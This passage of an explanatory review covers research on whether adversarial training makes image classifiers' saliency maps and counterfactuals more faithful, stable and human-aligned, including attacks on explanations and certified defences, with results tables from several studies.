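Other tests give mixed results for robust networks. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found that robust networks' maps located the labelled object better than standard networks' maps did. Robust networks also did better in the deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's probability for its answer falls. But standard networks always did better in the insertion test, which adds the highlighted pixels to an empty or blurred image and measures how far that probability rises.

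Both scores correlated strongly with the model's confidence, which may explain the contradiction. If one model gives lower probabilities than another at every step, it gets a better deletion score and a worse insertion score, even if the two models' maps are equally faithful. The location tests avoid this problem, but they measure whether a map is plausible rather than faithful.

*Smaller is Better* (2025) compared training methods on traffic signs. Adversarially trained networks had noisier and less faithful maps than pruned networks, which have some of their weights removed. Stronger adversarial training reduced the noise, but pruning is also worth trying when the main goal is readable maps.

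In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) used synthetic images for which the correct map is known. Each image has a background, an area that shows where the object is, and a smaller area with the features that distinguish its class. They scored the maps once on all three regions and once on the distinguishing features alone. Recall is the share of relevant pixels that the map finds, and precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant.

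| Score | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Three regions: recall | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Three regions: precision | 32.6% | 29.2% |
| Distinguishing features only: recall | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| Distinguishing features only: precision | 16.2% | 30.8% |

The robust network's map faded in the area that shows only the object's location, which lowered the scores for three regions, but it showed the distinguishing features much better. Adversarial training therefore helps someone who wants to know what separates one class from another, but may hide other information that a standard network's map shows. Even the robust network's map is far from accurate, since more than two-thirds of the pixels it highlights are not distinguishing features.

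### Budgets that are too large

Gong and colleagues also varied the budget on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0% when all values are equal and approaches 100% when one value dominates. They measured map quality with DiffROAR, which compares how informative the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are, with higher scores being better.

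| ε | Clean accuracy | Sparsity | Map quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 89.0% | 46.5% | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 90.5% | 56.7% | 2.95 |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 62.0% | 2.12 |
| 0.10 | 78.9% | 65.5% | 1.97 |

The smallest budget gave the best maps and lost no accuracy. Larger budgets made the maps sparser but less informative. At a budget of 0.10, most of the gain in quality disappeared and clean accuracy fell by 10 points. Choosing the budget by sparsity alone would therefore select the worst of the three defended networks.

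Medical images show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained networks to tell melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 images. Gradient maps from standard networks were noisy. With adversarial training, they fitted the lesion better as the ℓ2 budget grew, and were usually clearest between 3 and 5. From about 8 they became very noisy. (A budget of 4, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps.)

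The best budget differed between images and between kinds of map. A method that covers parts of the image one at a time worked well at a budget of 4.5 and poorly at several smaller ones. Maps also changed noticeably when the researchers retrained the network with a different random seed. They judged all the maps by eye, so their impression of the best budget needs to be tested with dermatologists.

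Some maps highlighted artefacts such as hairs or dark regions. The fault may lie in the network rather than the explanation. If the network uses hairs to diagnose melanoma, a map that highlights them is accurate, and the developer needs to see it.

### Images and tables of numbers

Explanations can also be counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A counterfactual for a refused loan might show that the applicant needed a higher income. A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles real cases of the other class.

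In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) compared counterfactuals for MNIST digits and for California Housing, a tabular dataset with eight measurements per case. Some counterfactuals only just crossed the decision boundary, while others went further, to inputs that the model treats as typical of the target class. The table shows their average distance from the nearest real examples of that class, so lower is better. Distances for the two datasets are not comparable.

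| Training budget (ℓ∞) | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: at boundary | MNIST: typical | Housing: clean accuracy | Housing: at boundary | Housing: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

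On MNIST, adversarial training at 0.1 made both kinds of counterfactual more plausible with no loss of clean accuracy. On the housing data, it made counterfactuals at the boundary more plausible but the others less plausible, and clean accuracy fell by up to 8.6 points.

Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training suits tabular data less well because a small change to a number can alter what the case means. A slightly different income or location, for example, can put a home in another price class. Training the model to ignore such changes teaches it something false, as does training it to ignore changes to an image that would lead people to label it differently. The study used one very small network for each dataset, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

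### Maps that are steadier in one sense only

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when the image barely does. For a simple model that applies a function H to a weighted sum of the inputs, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that

change in gradient ≤ max |H″| × ‖w‖² × change in input,

where w is the list of weights and H″ measures how sharply the function curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient never changes. Adversarial training should make maps steadier if it reduces the weights or the curvature.

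The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette by adding random noise that didn't change the model's answer. Maps from adversarially trained networks stayed more similar to the originals than maps from normally trained networks did. Sparsity may explain part of this similarity, since two mostly blank maps look alike even when they highlight different pixels. Gong and colleagues noticed the same effect with another kind of sparse map.

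A second measure, relative output stability, got worse. It compares the change in the map with the change in the model's output scores, and lower is better. For the plain gradient, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change even when the output hardly does.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the maps change more. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 40% and its output by 0.04, a ratio of 10. If it changes a robust network's map by 24% and its output by 0.02, the ratio is 12, even though the robust network's map changes less. Robust training is designed to reduce changes in the output, so it can worsen this measure when it works.

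Bhusal and colleagues tried to steady the maps by blurring the activity in an early layer and adding the result back to the original. Output stability barely improved on CIFAR-10, from 2.55 to 2.54, but improved more on Fashion-MNIST, from 13.12 to 11.77.

They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5:

| Network | Gives enough information | Makes me trust the classification |
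|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The students clearly preferred the robust networks' maps, though some found the ones without blurring sharp but incomplete. However, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%, so the students placed more trust in a network that made about twice as many mistakes. The study didn't ask the students to predict the network's answers or spot its errors, which would have shown whether the maps helped them understand it.

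Scores on faithfulness tests improved less than the ratings. On ImageNette, the plain gradient scored 0.13 with and without adversarial training. Integrated gradients, a map that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, improved from 0.33 to 0.40. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that even a very stable map can point to a misleading part of the image.

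### Robust classifiers still sort pictures differently from people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable gradients mean that robust classifiers recognise objects much as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, they used pictures on which robust classifiers disagree.

The researchers used four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, a program adjusted the input of an image generator until the two favoured different classes, such as lion and race car. This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The researchers also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures.

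| Compared with a participant's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other participants | 85.9% |
| Another participant, on average | 81.3% |
| The 17 other robust models, on average | 67.3% |
| The four classifiers, on pictures made with other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| The four classifiers, on pictures made to target them | 48.6% to 51.3% |

The design partly determines the result in the last row, which looks like the most damaging. The two targeted classifiers always disagree, so each answer matches exactly one of them, and the average agreement over all four classifiers has to be 50%. One classifier could still have scored well above that. In a simulation where people's answers followed one of the classifiers, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%. With people's actual answers, none of the four came close, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

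The other 17 models are better evidence, because the design did not fix their average. They agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with one another. More robust models were not noticeably closer to people than less robust ones.

Reznik and colleagues didn't include undefended classifiers, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brings models closer to human judgement. It may do so to some extent, since people in an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. The pictures in Reznik's study were also unusually contentious, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training images, and these pictures could lie well outside it. A map that looks sensible on a normal photograph is therefore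 weak evidence about how the model will classify an unusual one.

### Attacks on the explanation itself

An attacker can also change an image slightly to manipulate its explanation. The attacker can keep the model's answer but make the map highlight something irrelevant, which wastes an analyst's time or hides the real reason for the answer. Another option is to change the answer but keep the original map, so that an analyst sees no sign of the attack in the explanation. The attacker can also change both, so that the map convincingly supports the wrong answer.

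Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) compared defences against such attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used GradCAM, which combines the activity in a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse map of important regions. They tested a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and gave the attacker full access to the defended network.

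Plain adversarial training protected explanations surprisingly well, although it takes no account of them. In one test, the attacker tried to make the explanation map show a square without changing the model's answer. The attack succeeded on none of the images when the model was trained with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or a related method called MART. Two defences designed to protect explanations, ATEX and CRC, failed. Versions of adversarial training that also trained on manipulated explanations usually did no better than the plain methods and took up to six times as long.

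The comparison may favour the plain methods because they had ten rounds of training. The versions that included explanations had only a few because of the computation involved. The researchers couldn't explain why the plain methods worked so well, and they tested only one kind of map, one small network and one dataset.

The researchers calculated that the existing techniques reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. The methods that protected explanations best lost about 12 to 17 points. Clean accuracy was 79.8% for TRADES, 76.1% for ordinary adversarial training and 74.6% for MART, compared with at least 91.6% for the original networks.

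An older experiment found almost no protection. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked gradient maps on MNIST and measured how many of the top-ranked quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for a standard network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. Training directly against attacks on the map raised the overlap above 80%. The two studies used different maps and datasets, and the MNIST attack, with an ℓ2 size of 10, was probably much larger than those the network was trained to resist. Plain adversarial training may protect some kinds of map against small attacks, but developers can't assume it protects every kind.

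Levine and colleagues also found a way to protect a map without retraining the classifier. They add random noise to many copies of the image, mark the most important pixels in each copy and average the marks. This extends the proof behind randomized smoothing. Suppose an attacker's ℓ2 budget is ρ and the noise has standard deviation σ. A pixel marked in a share a of the copies is certain to stay ahead of one marked in a share b if

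Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ b.

The factor of 2 is needed because the attacker can lower one pixel's share while raising the other's. If ρ is a quarter of σ, a pixel marked in 90% of the copies still ranks above any pixel marked in 78% or fewer. The classifier still labels the original image, so its clean accuracy doesn't change. But each map requires thousands of copies, and the researchers' ImageNet guarantees cover only very small changes, with an ℓ2 size of 0.03.

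### Who benefits, and what it costs

Developers have the most to gain, because a clearer gradient can help them see which features a network uses. The best results came with small budgets on images, where Gong's ImageNette network and Senthilkumar's MNIST network produced better explanations with no measured loss of clean accuracy. At larger budgets, the loss was often 10 points or more, and the explanations did not always improve further.

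Margeloiu and colleagues recovered some of that accuracy by freezing the early layers of a robust network and retraining the later ones on unaltered images. Accuracy rose by about 3 points but stayed below that of a standard network, and the maps became less noisy. Gong and colleagues used records of where bird experts look to decide which pixels the training attack should change most. The overlap between the network's most important 5% of pixels and the experts' rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

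Doctors and other experts who use a model's answers may find the maps easier to read, but none of these studies shows that the maps improve their decisions. People who want to know how to change a decision a model made from a table of numbers have even less reason to expect a benefit, because the results on housing data were mixed.

A robust network's map also explains only that network. A hospital that keeps a more accurate standard model for diagnosis can't use a robust model's clearer maps to justify the standard model's answers, because the two may rely on different features. To use the clearer maps, the hospital has to diagnose with the robust model too and accept any extra mistakes it makes.
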